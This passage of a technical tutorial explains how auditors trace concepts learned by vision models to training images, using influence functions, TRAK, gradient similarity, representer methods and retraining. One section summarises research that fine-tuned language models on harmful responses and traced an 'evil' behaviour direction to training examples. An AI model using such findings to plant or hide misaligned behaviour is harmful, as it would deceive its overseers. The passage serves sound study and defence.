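For tracing, the individual matches are more useful than their average, which can hide the concept the auditor cares about. If four neurons have best matches of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the average is 0.75, although the second model seems to have nothing like the fourth neuron. The exemplars for both models should come from the same images, since different images could make the same concept look different.

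Checkpoints are much better for finding when a concept appeared in training than for finding which images contributed to it. Suppose a concept appears between two checkpoints 2,000 steps apart. At 256 images per step, the model processed 512,000 images in that interval. If this happened during the thirtieth pass through the data, the model had already processed every image 29 times, and any of those earlier passes could have contributed.

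The original CLIP already relied on text in photographs, so PubMedCLIP's reliance on annotations probably began before the radiology training. But the study doesn't report how the original CLIP compares the same X-rays, so the auditor can't tell whether the radiology images strengthened the tendency, weakened it or left it unchanged.

### When the training data is closed

An auditor often has the model but not its training images, so the claims they can make depend on what else is available. The table uses a watermark as the example concept.

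| Available evidence | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|
| All training images, with sources | 240 of the 260 active images in this class came from this website |
| A public dataset that the developer says it used | The watermark is common in this dataset, and the model may have learned from those images |
| A similar public dataset | The watermark often goes with this class in collections of this kind |
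| A published list that includes the website | The developer used some content from this website |
| None of these | The model responds to the watermark |

The second claim is weaker than the first because developers filter data and may use only part of a dataset. The third doesn't show that the model's own training data contained the watermark. A substitute is most convincing if it was collected from the same kind of websites and at about the same time as the training data. For CLIP, whose training images OpenAI has not released, auditors can use the LAION collections, which consist of captions and links to images on the web. Many images will have disappeared or changed since the links were collected, so today's counts may differ from those at the time of training.

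If another developer has trained a similar model on the substitute dataset, the auditor can check whether that model also learned the concept. If it did, such data can produce the concept with that training method, but the closed model may have learned it differently.

Documentation sometimes identifies the data for one training stage but not another. PubMedCLIP's radiology images come from ROCO, a named research dataset, but CLIP's own training images are closed. An auditor could make a full table for the radiology stage but would have to rely on substitutes for CLIP's web images.

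In the EU, the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. A narrow classifier, such as one for skin lesions, would normally fall outside this rule, though a general model underneath it may not. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain:

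- For images, the provider selects one of three size ranges: fewer than 1 million, 1 million to 1 billion, or more than 1 billion. It also describes the types of image in general terms.
- The provider names each large public dataset and, if possible, links to it. "Large" means more than 3% of all the public data of that type used in training. If public datasets supplied a billion images, one with 20 million would need only a general description.
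- For data licensed from rightsholders, the provider states only that it has such data and whether it includes images, text or other types. It has to name other private datasets only if they are publicly known.
- For material collected from the web, the provider gives the dates of collection and lists the top 10% of domain names by amount of content. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer.

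The summary covers every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning, but it doesn't have to identify individual works or give the exact mix of sources. If another company modifies the model and becomes the provider of the new version, that company's summary covers only the data it added and names the original model. An auditor who knows at which stage the model learned the concept therefore knows whose summary to read.

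Many providers have not yet published a summary. Those whose models were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to do so. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, assessed five summaries and found that four met the required standard. In March 2026, they found none from OpenAI, Google or xAI. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on 2 August 2026 (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Later that month, it sent formal requests for information to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*).

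In the worked example, even a complete summary could confirm only that the provider had taken content from the website. It wouldn't give the auditor the number of images in the class (300) or the number on which the unit is active (240), or a way to calculate them. The website's absence from the list is weak evidence against it as a source, because the list leaves out up to 90% of the domains, and more for small companies. The website's images could also have reached the model through a public dataset that someone else collected. The Commission recommends that providers tell rightsholders and others with a legitimate interest, on request, whether they used content from an unlisted domain, but answering is voluntary.

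## Estimating which training images shaped the concept

Counting the images that activate a unit shows where a concept occurs, but an image can contain a concept without having caused the model to learn it. Suppose a linear model has one weight for a horse's shape and one for a copyright tag. Training finds the weights with the smallest sum of squares that give every horse photograph a score of 1. With one photograph showing both the horse and the tag, the weights are $(0.5,\,0.5)$. Adding a second photograph with both doesn't change the weights, because the model already scores it correctly. Adding a photograph of a horse without a tag changes them to $(1,\,0)$. The photograph without the tag therefore has the largest effect on the model's use of the tag.

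A search by activation would return the two tagged photographs and rank the third last. To find images like the third, the auditor needs to know each image's counterfactual influence. Training data attribution methods try to estimate this from one or a few trained models, without retraining for every image.

### The influence function

Influence functions come from robust statistics, where they served to study outliers. They replace the removal of an image with a very small change in its weight during training. Let $L(z,\theta)$ be the loss on training example $z$ when the model's weights are $\theta$. Training finds the weights $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss over $n$ examples. Giving one example a little extra weight $\epsilon$ changes the problem to

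$$\hat\theta_\epsilon=\arg\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L(z_i,\theta)+\epsilon L(z,\theta).$$

At the minimum, the gradient of this expression is zero. It has to stay zero as $\epsilon$ changes, so its derivative with respect to $\epsilon$ is zero as well. At $\epsilon=0$ this gives

$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}+\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)=0,
\qquad\text{so}\qquad
\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta),$$

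where the Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. If $q(\theta)$ is any quantity the auditor cares about, called the query, the chain rule gives the influence of $z$ on it:

$$I_q(z)=-\nabla_\theta q(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta).$$

From right to left, the three factors are the direction in which the example would change the weights, how much the rest of the training data allows them to change, and how much the query depends on that change. Removing the example corresponds to $\epsilon=-1/n$, so the predicted change in $q$ is $-I_q(z)/n$.

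For example, let the model be a single number $\theta$ fitted to the values 1, 2, 3 and 10 with the loss $\tfrac12(\theta-x)^2$. The best fit is the average, 4. Here $H=1$, and the influence of the value 10 on $\theta$ is 6. The predicted change in $\theta$ from removing that value is $-6/4=-1.5$, but the average falls by 2, because removing one of four values is not a very small change.

The derivation assumes that training reached a unique minimum, which is rarely true of neural networks. Researchers usually add a multiple of the identity matrix to $H$, a step called damping, so that it has a well-behaved inverse. $H$ is also very large. A network with 10 million weights has a Hessian with 100 trillion entries, so in practice the auditor has to approximate it. EK-FAC, a common choice for large models, approximates each layer's part of the Hessian separately, using much smaller matrices.

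### Using a concept as the query

In most applications, the query is the loss on one test image. Such a score covers everything that affects the prediction, including the background, the object and its pose. Kowal and colleagues instead use the activation of a concept direction. With $\mathbf{v}$ for the direction and $\mathbf{a}_\ell(x)$ for the activations of layer $\ell$ on a test input $x$, the influence of training example $z$ on the concept is

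$$I_{\mathbf v}(z)=-\nabla_\theta\big[\mathbf{v}^\top\mathbf{a}_\ell(x)\big]^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z).$$

A positive score means that more weight on $z$ would strengthen the concept's activation on $x$. The published formula leaves out the minus sign, which reverses the order. The auditor still needs test inputs and can average the gradients over several of them. For a copyright tag, the inputs could be a few dozen pictures with tags.

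This query concerns whether the model detects the concept. The activations at layer $\ell$ don't depend on later weights, so the auditor can learn little from the score about how later layers came to use the tag as evidence for a horse. To trace that, the auditor can use the effect from the paired-picture test as the query, which is the horse score with the tag minus the horse score without it. Its gradient is the difference of two ordinary gradients, so the rest of the calculation stays the same.

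The score also treats $\mathbf{v}$ as fixed. A model trained without some images might represent the same concept along a slightly different direction, and the score would not distinguish this from a weaker concept.

### From the full formula to a plain projection

Kowal and colleagues use the full formula to derive a series of scores that take less compute. Let $J(x)$ be the matrix of derivatives of the layer's activations with respect to the weights, and let $\mathbf{g}(z)=\nabla_{\mathbf a_\ell}L(z)$ be the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations. The table keeps the minus signs.

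| Score | Formula | What the step discards |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Influence | $-\mathbf{v}^\top J(x)\,H^{-1}J(z)^\top\mathbf{g}(z)$ | |
| No curvature ($H=I$) | $-\mathbf{v}^\top J(x)J(z)^\top\mathbf{g}(z)$ | How the other training examples limit changes to the weights |
| No shared weights ($JJ^\top=I$) | $-\mathbf{v}^\top\mathbf{g}(z)$ | The test input, and whether it and $z$ depend on the same weights |
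| Projection Difference | $\mathbf{v}^\top[\mathbf{a}(x_z,y_z)-\mathbf{a}(x_z,y'_z)]$ | The exact gradient |
| Vector Filter | $\mathbf{v}^\top\mathbf{a}(x_z,y_z)$ | What the model already does with the example |

In the last two rows, $x_z$ is a prompt in the training data, $y_z$ is its response, and $y'_z$ is the response the model would have written. The difference is large if training on the example would push the model's responses towards the concept. Projection Difference has no direct equivalent for an ordinary image classifier. A classifier doesn't take the label as input, so its activations are the same for the right label and the predicted one, and every score would be zero. The Vector Filter can be applied to images, but there it is the same as the projection used in the search by activation.

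The third score takes only slightly more compute and still distinguishes an image that shows the concept from one the model would learn from. If a two-class classifier has output $\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{a}$ and gives probability $p$ to the correct class, then $\mathbf{g}=-(1-p)\,\mathbf{w}$ for a positive image, so the score is $(1-p)\,\mathbf{v}^\top\mathbf{w}$. When $\mathbf{v}^\top\mathbf{w}=1$, an image with a projection of 5 and $p=0.99$ scores 0.01, while one with a projection of 1 and $p=0.6$ scores 0.40, which reverses their ranking by plain projection.

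However, the gradient comes from the finished model. The first image may have a small gradient now because the model learned so much from it early in training. Computing scores at several checkpoints would help reveal this.

### Tests on language models

Kowal and colleagues tested these scores by fine-tuning two language models on four datasets, half of which consisted of bad responses, such as dangerous medical advice or insecure code. They ranked the examples by their influence on an "evil" direction, removed the highest-scoring ones, retrained the models, and had another language model judge the result. The models became less "evil" when these examples were removed and more "evil" when trained only on them. For Qwen2.5-7B, Concept Influence worked better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. The projection methods were competitive when the training examples resembled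 the behaviour being tested, but the Vector Filter sometimes failed completely on a dataset of school mathematics mistakes, which have little visible connection to "evil".

Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with Concept Influence, 1,161 with ordinary influence functions, 142 with Projection Difference and 57 with the Vector Filter. The first two figures exclude the time to compute the inverse Hessian. At the same rates, scoring a collection the size of ImageNet would take about 17 days with Concept Influence and 20 hours with the Vector Filter, though images and text may take different amounts of time.

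The Vector Filter, the method that needs the least compute, also did best in one realistic test. Fine-tuning a model on the human-written OpenAssistant conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of examples that the filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an "evil" score of 0.8. This shows that the filter is useful for cleaning a dataset, but it is weaker evidence about tracing, because a filter can remove toxic text without identifying which examples caused the model's behaviour.

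Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, trace individual components of language models. They measure what a component does with a function $f_{\text{probe}}$ and use only its own weights $\theta_{\text{sub}}$:

$$I(z)=-\nabla_{\theta_{\text{sub}}}L(z)^\top\,\hat H_{\theta_{\text{sub}}}^{-1}\,\nabla_{\theta_{\text{sub}}}f_{\text{probe}} .$$

The main example is the induction head, which continues repeated sequences. If the text contained "A B" earlier and the model has just read another "A", an induction head makes "B" more likely. In four Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million weights, removing up to 10% of the training examples, chosen by influence, delayed the appearance of induction heads. Repeating those examples made the heads appear sooner. Removing or repeating the same number of random examples had a negligible effect. The most influential examples were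 often highly repetitive, such as XML and LaTeX code, and some were just the same few letters repeated.

The models eventually reached similar induction scores with or without the chosen examples, though. The heads kept developing even when training excluded 95% of the examples during the critical period. Chen and colleagues conclude that the chosen examples mostly affect how fast the heads form, and that whether the heads form at all depends on the training data as a whole. Some visual concepts may work the same way. An auditor looking for the images responsible for high-low frequency detectors might find thousands that make the detectors form faster but none that are necessary.

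The method also counts only an image's direct effects on the component's own weights. It misses any influence the image has on a unit by changing earlier layers. This could matter a lot in a vision model, since a unit for copyright tags presumably depends on earlier units for edges and letters.

Nobody seems to have published the same kind of test for concepts in a vision model, and Kowal and colleagues leave multimodal models to future work. The closest work on images estimates which training images shaped a probe. Nolting and colleagues did this for the gorilla model. They say the study most similar to theirs is by Konz and colleagues, who applied TRAK to concept probes.

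### TRAK

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) makes attribution practical by approximating the network with a much simpler model, for which there is already a good estimate of leave-one-out effects. For a classifier, the output $f$ is the log-odds of the correct class, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The method has five steps.

1. Approximate $f$ by a function that is linear in the weights, using its gradient at the trained weights. Training the network then looks like fitting a logistic regression in which each image's gradient is its list of features.
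2. Multiply each gradient by a random matrix $P$ to shorten it from millions of numbers to $k$ numbers, $\boldsymbol\phi_i=P^\top\nabla_\theta f(z_i)$. With high probability, this roughly preserves the dot products between gradients.
3. Compute a score for each training image $i$. With $\Phi$ for the matrix whose rows are the $\boldsymbol\phi_i$, and $p_i$ for the probability the model gives to the correct class of image $i$,

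$$\tau_i(z)=\boldsymbol\phi(z)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\boldsymbol\phi_i\,(1-p_i).$$

4. Repeat this for several models, each trained on a random part of the training set, and average. (The published version averages the factor $1-p_i$ separately from the rest.)
5. Move every score towards zero by a fixed amount, and set those that would cross zero to zero.

For example, let $k=1$, and suppose three training images have $\phi_i=2,1,1$ and $1-p_i=0.01,\,0.5,\,0.1$. Then $\Phi^\top\Phi=6$. For a test image with $\phi=3$, the scores are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.05. The first training image has the largest dot product with the test image, but it gets the lowest score because the model already classifies it almost perfectly.

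Park and colleagues tested how well TRAK estimates the change in a model's output when its training set changes. They trained 500 networks, five on each of 100 random halves of the training set. For each half, they added up the TRAK scores of its images, then checked whether the sums ranked the halves in the same order as the networks' actual outputs did. TRAK did about as well as datamodels, a method that fits its scores to the outputs of retrained models, with less than a hundredth of the computation. TRAK needs only a handful of retrained models, while datamodels may need tens of thousands.

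An auditor can replace the gradient of $f$ for the test image with the gradient of the concept's activation. The training side of the formula assumes that each image has its own loss. This is true of classifiers, but in CLIP's training, the loss for one image also depends on the other images and captions in the batch. Park and colleagues adapted TRAK to CLIP-style models trained on MS COCO, a far smaller set of captioned images than the original CLIP's.

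### Gradient similarity

A simpler score compares the gradient of the loss on a training image with that on a test image. Suppose the auditor takes one small training step that lowers the loss on $z_i$ by $\epsilon$. To a first approximation, the loss on the test image falls by

$$\epsilon\,\frac{\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}})^\top\nabla_\theta L(z_i)}{\lVert\nabla_\theta L(z_i)\rVert^2}.$$

Dividing the dot product by the lengths of both gradients instead gives their cosine,

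$$S(z_i,z_{\text{test}})=\cos\big(\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}),\,\nabla_\theta L(z_i)\big),$$

known as Grad-Cos. It is 1 if both images would change the weights in the same direction and $-1$ if they would change them in opposite directions. Apart from the division by the lengths, it is the "no curvature" score from the earlier table with an ordinary test image as the query.

Grad-Cos therefore measures whether one more training step on an image would help now, which can differ from what the image did during training. If two thousand images push the weights in the same direction, they all score highly, even though removing any one of them would barely change the model.

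The main difficulty is storing or recomputing the gradients. With 50,000 training images and 11 million weights, there are 550 billion gradient values. TRAK reduces this number with random projection. *GraSS* (NeurIPS 2025) compresses gradients further by exploiting their many near-zero entries.

### Representer methods

A representer method divides an output into contributions from the training images, in the same way as the sum for a linear probe. It keeps the trained network up to its last feature layer, refits the final layer, and writes the contribution of image $i$ as

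$$A_i(x)=\alpha_i\,\mathbf{h}(x_i)^\top\mathbf{h}(x),$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ stands for the features. In the original version, representer point selection, $\alpha_i$ is proportional to how much the loss on image $i$ would fall if its output rose. Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues (2024), in *DualView*, replace the final layer with a support vector machine, a classifier that depends only on the training images near or beyond its boundary. All other images get $\alpha_i=0$, so the list of contributors is short. A later version is called DualXDA.

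These scores measure constitution, so, as with the gorilla probe, they can't show which images taught the network to detect the concept.

A small example from Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, makes the calculation concrete. The correct answer for an input $(x_1,x_2)$ is $x_1+x_2$. All training points but one lie on the first axis. The exception is $(0,c)$, with the answer $c$. Ridge regression fits a linear model while penalising large weights by a factor $\lambda$. For a test point $(0,t)$, training point $i$ contributes $\alpha_iy_i$ to the prediction, where

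$$\alpha_i=\frac{t}{c^2+\lambda}\,x_{i2}.$$

Every point on the first axis has $x_{i2}=0$ and contributes nothing. If $c=2$, $\lambda=1$ and $t=3$, the exceptional point has $\alpha=3\times2/5=1.2$ and contributes $1.2\times2=2.4$, which is the whole prediction. The correct answer is 3, and the penalty accounts for the difference. All of this contribution comes from the point's second coordinate, because its first is zero.

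Removing the exceptional point would lower the prediction from 2.4 to 0, so constitution and counterfactual influence agree here. The influence function estimates a fall of only 0.48, because it assumes that the fit hardly changes, but this point is the only source of information about $x_2$. TRAK's underlying formula for logistic regression corrects for this by dividing by a term that becomes small for such points. In ridge regression, the corresponding denominator is $1-0.8=0.2$, and $0.48/0.2$ gives the correct fall of 2.4. Park and colleagues left the denominator out because it made little difference in their experiments, but it could matter for a rare concept that only one or two images show.

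If the training data contains ten copies of the exceptional point, the prediction rises to 2.93, and each copy contributes 0.293. But removing one copy lowers the prediction by only 0.008, while removing all ten lowers it to zero. A representer method would therefore list all ten as contributors, whereas a leave-one-out method would assign little influence to each.

### Cost and accuracy on the same images

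Yolcu and colleagues compared several methods on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They used two tests that matter for an audit. In the first, they mislabeled some training images and checked how early these came up in a ranking by influence. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In the second, they put a fixed mark on some training images of one class, so that the mark became a shortcut. They then added the mark to test images from other classes. When this made the network predict the marked class, they checked whether the highest-ranked training image carried the mark. Random guessing would succeed 3% of the time.

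| Method | Preparation | Time per test image | Extra memory | Wrong labels found | Marked image ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function, last layer only | none reported | 785 s | none reported | 0.907 | 0% |
| Gradient similarity, with projection | 1,067 s | 0.016 s | 5,480 MB | 0.276 | 50.0% |
| Representer point selection | 65 s | 0.003 s | 21 MB | 0.532 | 59.7% |
| DualView | 42 s | 0.003 s | 21 MB | 0.826 | 43.0% |

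The influence function was best at finding wrong labels but never ranked a marked image first. This may be partly because it estimates the effect of removing a single image. The marked images are nearly interchangeable as examples of the shortcut, so removing any one of them might change little, as with the ten points above. However, the influence function also failed completely on handwritten digits, and limiting it to the last layer may have contributed to the result. The CIFAR-10 figures for the mark come from only 72 test images, because the network mostly did not rely on the shortcut.

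The influence function is better for finding a few mislabelled images that caused the model's errors, but an auditor looking for tagged horse photographs would do better with one of the other methods.

### Which part of the training image?

A ranked list of training images still leaves open which part of each image matters. A horse photograph may be on the list because of its tag, its meadow or its horse. Training feature attribution, the method that Bacha and George propose, answers this with a heatmap of the *training* image. They compute Grad-Cos for a pair of images and take its gradient with respect to the training image's pixels:

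$$\text{heatmap}=\nabla_{x_i}S(z_i,z_{\text{test}}).$$

A pixel gets a high value in the heatmap if changing it slightly would change the score a lot. To reduce noise, the method averages the heatmaps of many slightly altered copies of the training image.

The same training image gives different heatmaps for different test images. In one example from PASCAL VOC 2012, the heatmap for a training photograph of a person and a dog highlights the person when the test image shows a person, and the dog when it shows a dog. In a vision transformer, the heatmaps have a visible grid of 16-by-16-pixel patches, which limits how precisely they can locate something small.

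Bacha and George tested the heatmaps on CIFAR-10 with a small convolutional network. They set aside a tenth of the training images and, for each of 50 test images, picked the 20 set-aside images with the highest Grad-Cos scores. For each of the resulting 1,000 pairs, they kept some of the set-aside image's pixels, replaced the rest with the dataset's average, took one training step on the result, and measured how the loss on the test image changed. If the heatmap is right, a step using the highest-valued pixels should lower the loss more than a step using random ones.

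| Pixels kept | Change in loss, random pixels | Change in loss, top pixels | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.083 | −0.156 | −0.073 (−0.116 to −0.030) |
| 20% | +0.083 | −0.078 | −0.161 (−0.215 to −0.108) |
| 40% | +0.050 | −0.052 | −0.103 (−0.147 to −0.059) |
| 70% | −0.079 | −0.100 | −0.021 (−0.057 to +0.016) |
| 100% | −0.218 | −0.218 | 0 |

The top pixels helped more for every share up to 60%. The intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat the pairs as independent although each test image appears in 20 of them. More importantly, the network had never trained on the set-aside images, so the experiment shows that the heatmaps identify pixels the network would learn from in one further step, not that they identify the pixels it did learn from.

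In their second experiment, they planted a shortcut by adding a red square to the bottom right corner of training images with sheep, then fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to tell sheep from cows. The test images had no square, and the network often mistook the sheep in them for cows. For one such mistake, Grad-CAM, a common heatmap method, highlighted the sheep in the test image. It couldn't have highlighted the cause, which was the absence of the square. Grad-Cos returned training images of sheep with red squares, and their heatmaps highlighted the square.

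This is an advantage over the horse heatmaps at the start of the audit, which revealed the tag only because it was visible in the pictures being explained. A heatmap of an untagged horse photograph that the model failed to recognise would not have revealed the tag. However, the square was large, bright and always in the same place, so a natural shortcut may be harder to see.

Bacha and George also varied how common the shortcut was. They trained the small network on dogs, ships and cars, changing the share of dog images with a coloured patch from 0% to 100% in 17 steps, and then put the patch on test images of ships. As the patch became more common among the dogs, the network mistook more patched ships for dogs, and the heatmaps of the most harmful training images concentrated more on the patch. The measurement used only five ships at each step, so the trend is more convincing than any single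 value.

The method can also help explain ordinary mistakes. For a sheep that another model classified as a dog, the two most harmful training images were a Dalmatian that looked rather like the sheep and a picture of a dog and a sheep together, in which the heatmap highlighted the dog.

All these experiments start from a prediction, but Bacha and George name extending the method to higher-level concepts as a long-term goal. An auditor could try this by replacing the gradient of the test image's loss with that of the concept's activation. The heatmap would then show which part of a training image would strengthen or weaken the concept.

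### Atypical images that rank high for everything

An influence score depends partly on the size of the training image's gradient. A mislabelled or very unusual image has a high loss and usually a large gradient, so it can rank near the top for many unrelated queries. When Bacha and George tried influence functions, the top images often looked like outliers, while the top images from Grad-Cos resembled the test image.

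One remedy, called RelatIF, divides the influence by how much the image would change the weights overall:

$$S_{\text{RelatIF}}(z_i)=\frac{I_q(z_i)}{\lVert H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z_i)\rVert}.$$

This favours images whose effect is specific to the query. With very strong damping, the ranking becomes the same as that of Grad-Cos.

The correction can also hide a real effect, because an unusual image may have strongly influenced this concept along with many others. A useful check is to compute the same scores for about 20 unrelated directions in the same layer. An image that ranks in the top hundred for most of them is unlikely to explain this concept in particular. Chen and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that influential examples overlapped much more among induction heads than between induction heads and other heads.

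### Lookalikes mistaken for causes

Gradient similarity tends to produce lists of images that all resemble the query, but resemblance alone doesn't show that an image influenced the model. Bacha and George chose Grad-Cos partly because it had done best in earlier tests of whether the top image belongs to the same class or subclass as the test image. These tests favor methods that pick similar images, and they don't measure whether the model would have been different without those images. Park and colleagues warn that visual similarity doesn't fully capture influence. In their comparison, similarity between representations was a poor predictor of how outputs changed after retraining.

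The auditor can compare the attribution list with a list of the images that most activate the unit. If the two are nearly identical, attribution has added little for its extra compute, and its list is evidence only of where the concept occurs. Images that rank high in attribution but hardly activate the unit, like the horse without a tag, may be noise, but they are interesting because a search by activation would have missed them.

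### Different approximations and different training runs

Scores also depend on choices unrelated to the data. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) examines TRAK's steps separately. Replacing the model with a linear approximation preserved about 75–80% of the entries in the lists of most influential examples. Random projection to too few dimensions distorted the rankings more. The top example matched the reference ranking in 68% of cases with 1,350 dimensions, 44% with 900, and 26% with 450. An auditor who wants to name a single photograph as the source should therefore repeat the calculation with more dimensions and several random projection matrices.

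Choosing another family of methods can change the results even more. In Kowal and colleagues' experiments, scores from Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions had correlations of only 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the four datasets. Some disagreement is expected because the queries differ. But computing Concept Influence from only every fifth or sixth layer also changed the scores. Their correlations with the full calculation were 0.6 to 0.7 on two datasets and above 0.9 on nearly all the others.

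Two training runs on the same data can produce different models, and the difference can't be attributed to the data. TRAK averages over several models to reduce this problem. The average describes what the training procedure tends to do with the data, but the auditor usually wants to explain one particular model, which may have learned the concept by chance. To average over models for a concept, the auditor also has to find the matching direction in each one, for instance by training a new probe. Park and colleagues also allow several checkpoints from a single run instead of separate models, which takes less compute and stays closer to the model under audit.

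### Adding up scores for a group

An auditor who suspects a website will want one score for all its images. Most methods add up the individual scores, which fails when the images are redundant. In the ridge example with ten copies, the leave-one-out effects add up to 0.08, but removing all ten changes the prediction by 2.93. The 240 images from one website in the earlier worked example could also each have a score near zero, even if the model would never have learned the concept without them.

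TRAK reduces this problem by training its models on random parts of the data, so some are trained on fewer of the copies. But a random half of the training set will still contain about 120 of the 240 images, and probably never fewer than 80, so the auditor can't learn from these models what happens without the website. The auditor can use the summed scores to decide which sources to test first, but should not use them to estimate the effect of removing one.

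## Checking a traced origin by removing images and retraining

The direct way to check a suspected source is to retrain the model without it. Suppose the horse classifier no longer responds to copyright tags after training without one website's photographs, but still does after training without the same number of other photographs. Then the website's photographs were necessary for the response, at least with this training procedure.

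Let $S$ be the training set, $R$ the suspected images, $R'$ a control set of the same size, and $f$ some measurement of the concept. The auditor wants to know

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}\big[f(S\setminus R')\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[f(S\setminus R)\big].$$

The expectations are averages over repeated training runs, because the initial random weights and the order of the images differ between runs.

### Setting up the experiment

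1. Write down the suspected images, the measurement and the smallest change that would matter.
2. Train several models on all the images. If only a few of them learn the concept, the audited model may have learned it partly by chance.
3. Remove the suspected images, along with any near copies, and train several models on the rest.
4. Do the same with control images, drawing a new random set for each run.
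5. Remove every image known to show the concept, whatever its source, and train several models again.
6. Measure the concept in all the models in the same way, on images that none of them has trained on.

Step 5 checks the measurement. If the result stays the same after every known example is removed, either the model learns the concept from something else or the measurement can't detect that the concept is gone.

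The auditor can't directly compare directions between the retrained models. Suppose one network's activations are a rotated copy of another's, so that $\mathbf{x}_2=U\mathbf{x}_1$ and $\mathbf{t}_2=U\mathbf{t}_1$. Every image then has the same projection in both networks, because $\mathbf{t}_2^\top\mathbf{x}_2=\mathbf{t}_1^\top U^\top U\mathbf{x}_1=\mathbf{t}_1^\top\mathbf{x}_1$. But if $U$ is a quarter turn, the directions could be $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, whose cosine similarity is zero. The auditor can instead fit a new probe to each model or, preferably, use pairs of images that differ only in the concept.

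The following invented numbers continue the example of a class with 1,300 images, 260 of them tagged, where 240 of the tagged images came from one website.

| Training set | Runs | Average effect of adding a tag |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 10 | 0.26 |
| Without 240 random images of the class | 10 | 0.25 |
| Without the website's 240 tagged images | 10 | 0.09 |
| Without all 260 tagged images of the class | 10 | 0.02 |

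If the effect varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, the difference between two averages has a standard error of $0.05\sqrt{2/10}\approx0.022$. The measured $\Delta$ is $0.25-0.09=0.16$, about seven standard errors. The website's images caused most of the effect, but the 20 tagged images from elsewhere are enough to produce some of it.

### Choosing the control images

Removing 240 tagged horse photographs also removes 240 examples of horses, so the 240 control images should come from the same class. Drawing them at random from the whole class removes about 48 tagged images and keeps the tagged share at 20%. Removing only untagged images would raise that share to 24.5% and leave the model fewer examples from which to learn to recognize horses without the tag. The control models might then rely on the tag more than the original did, which would exaggerate $\Delta$.

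When a concept appears in more than half of the training images, there aren't enough other images to remove for a control of the same size. *Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI* (2026) describes models that reconstruct pictures from brain scans of people looking at them. To test the role of animal pictures, the researchers deleted all 1,934 of them from one person's training set and compared this with deleting 1,934 pictures without animals. The smaller amount of data did not explain the loss in performance on animals. They couldn't run the same control for pictures of people, because the set had 4,636 of those and only 4,364 others.

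Masking avoids this problem because it paints over the suspicious part of each image and leaves the number of images the same. It also removes only the tag, whereas removing a website's photographs also removes the lighting, breeds and meadows in them. If removing the photographs weakens the response but masking the tag doesn't, something else in those photographs probably contributed.

The mask can itself become a new shortcut. If only horse photographs have a grey box in the bottom-left corner, the model can learn to predict "horse" from the box. To reduce this risk, the auditor should fill the area to match its surroundings and make the same kind of edit to a random selection of images from every class.

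### How many training runs?

Removing one training image rarely changes a model more than the randomness of training does. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, trained small networks on 500 images from CIFAR-10, with and without each image. For every pair of a training image and a test image, they tested whether the removal changed the loss by more than training noise would. The average p-value was 0.69 when the runs started from different random weights, and 0.49 when the runs shared initial weights and differed only in the order of the images. For a typical pair, they could not tell the effect from noise. They found a consistent effect for a few pairs and recommend trusting attribution only for such pairs.

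Removing a group of images has a larger effect than removing one, but the noise from retraining is still considerable. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, trained networks several times on each of many random subsets of the data and separated the variance between subsets, $\sigma_F^2$, from the variance between runs on the same subset, $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, the median ratio of $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ to $\sigma_F^2$ was 3.43, so the random seed mattered more than the choice of images. For two language models, the ratios were only 0.19 and 0.39.

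Averaging $R$ runs per subset divides the noise by $R$, so the variance between the averages is

$$\sigma_F^2+\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{R}.$$

At a ratio of 3.43, noise makes up 77% of this variance with one run per subset, 41% with five and 15% with twenty. But the auditor can estimate $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ from as few as two runs per subset and subtract its share, which gives a fairer estimate of how much the result depends on which control images happened to be removed.

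The auditor can also reduce the noise by pairing the runs. In a leave-one-out test on GPT-2, *LoRIF* (2026) used the same initial weights, data order and batches for the runs with and without the removed example. When the auditor removes hundreds of images, the batches can't stay identical, but the runs can still start from the same weights.

Small effects still take many training runs to detect. With the standard deviation of 0.05 from the invented example, a difference of 0.03 reaches three standard errors only with 50 runs for each training set. Still, auditing one concept takes far less retraining than evaluating an attribution method. The invented example needs 40 runs, while the protocol in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) needs 1,800 per method, for 100 test images, six removal sizes and three random seeds.

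### Snakes and high-low frequencies

Konz and colleagues' *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) seems to be the first study to retrain vision models without the images that attribution had linked to a concept. The researchers trained 20 ResNet-18 networks that differed only in random seed on a tenth of ImageNet (about 128,000 images). The networks reached about 45% accuracy.

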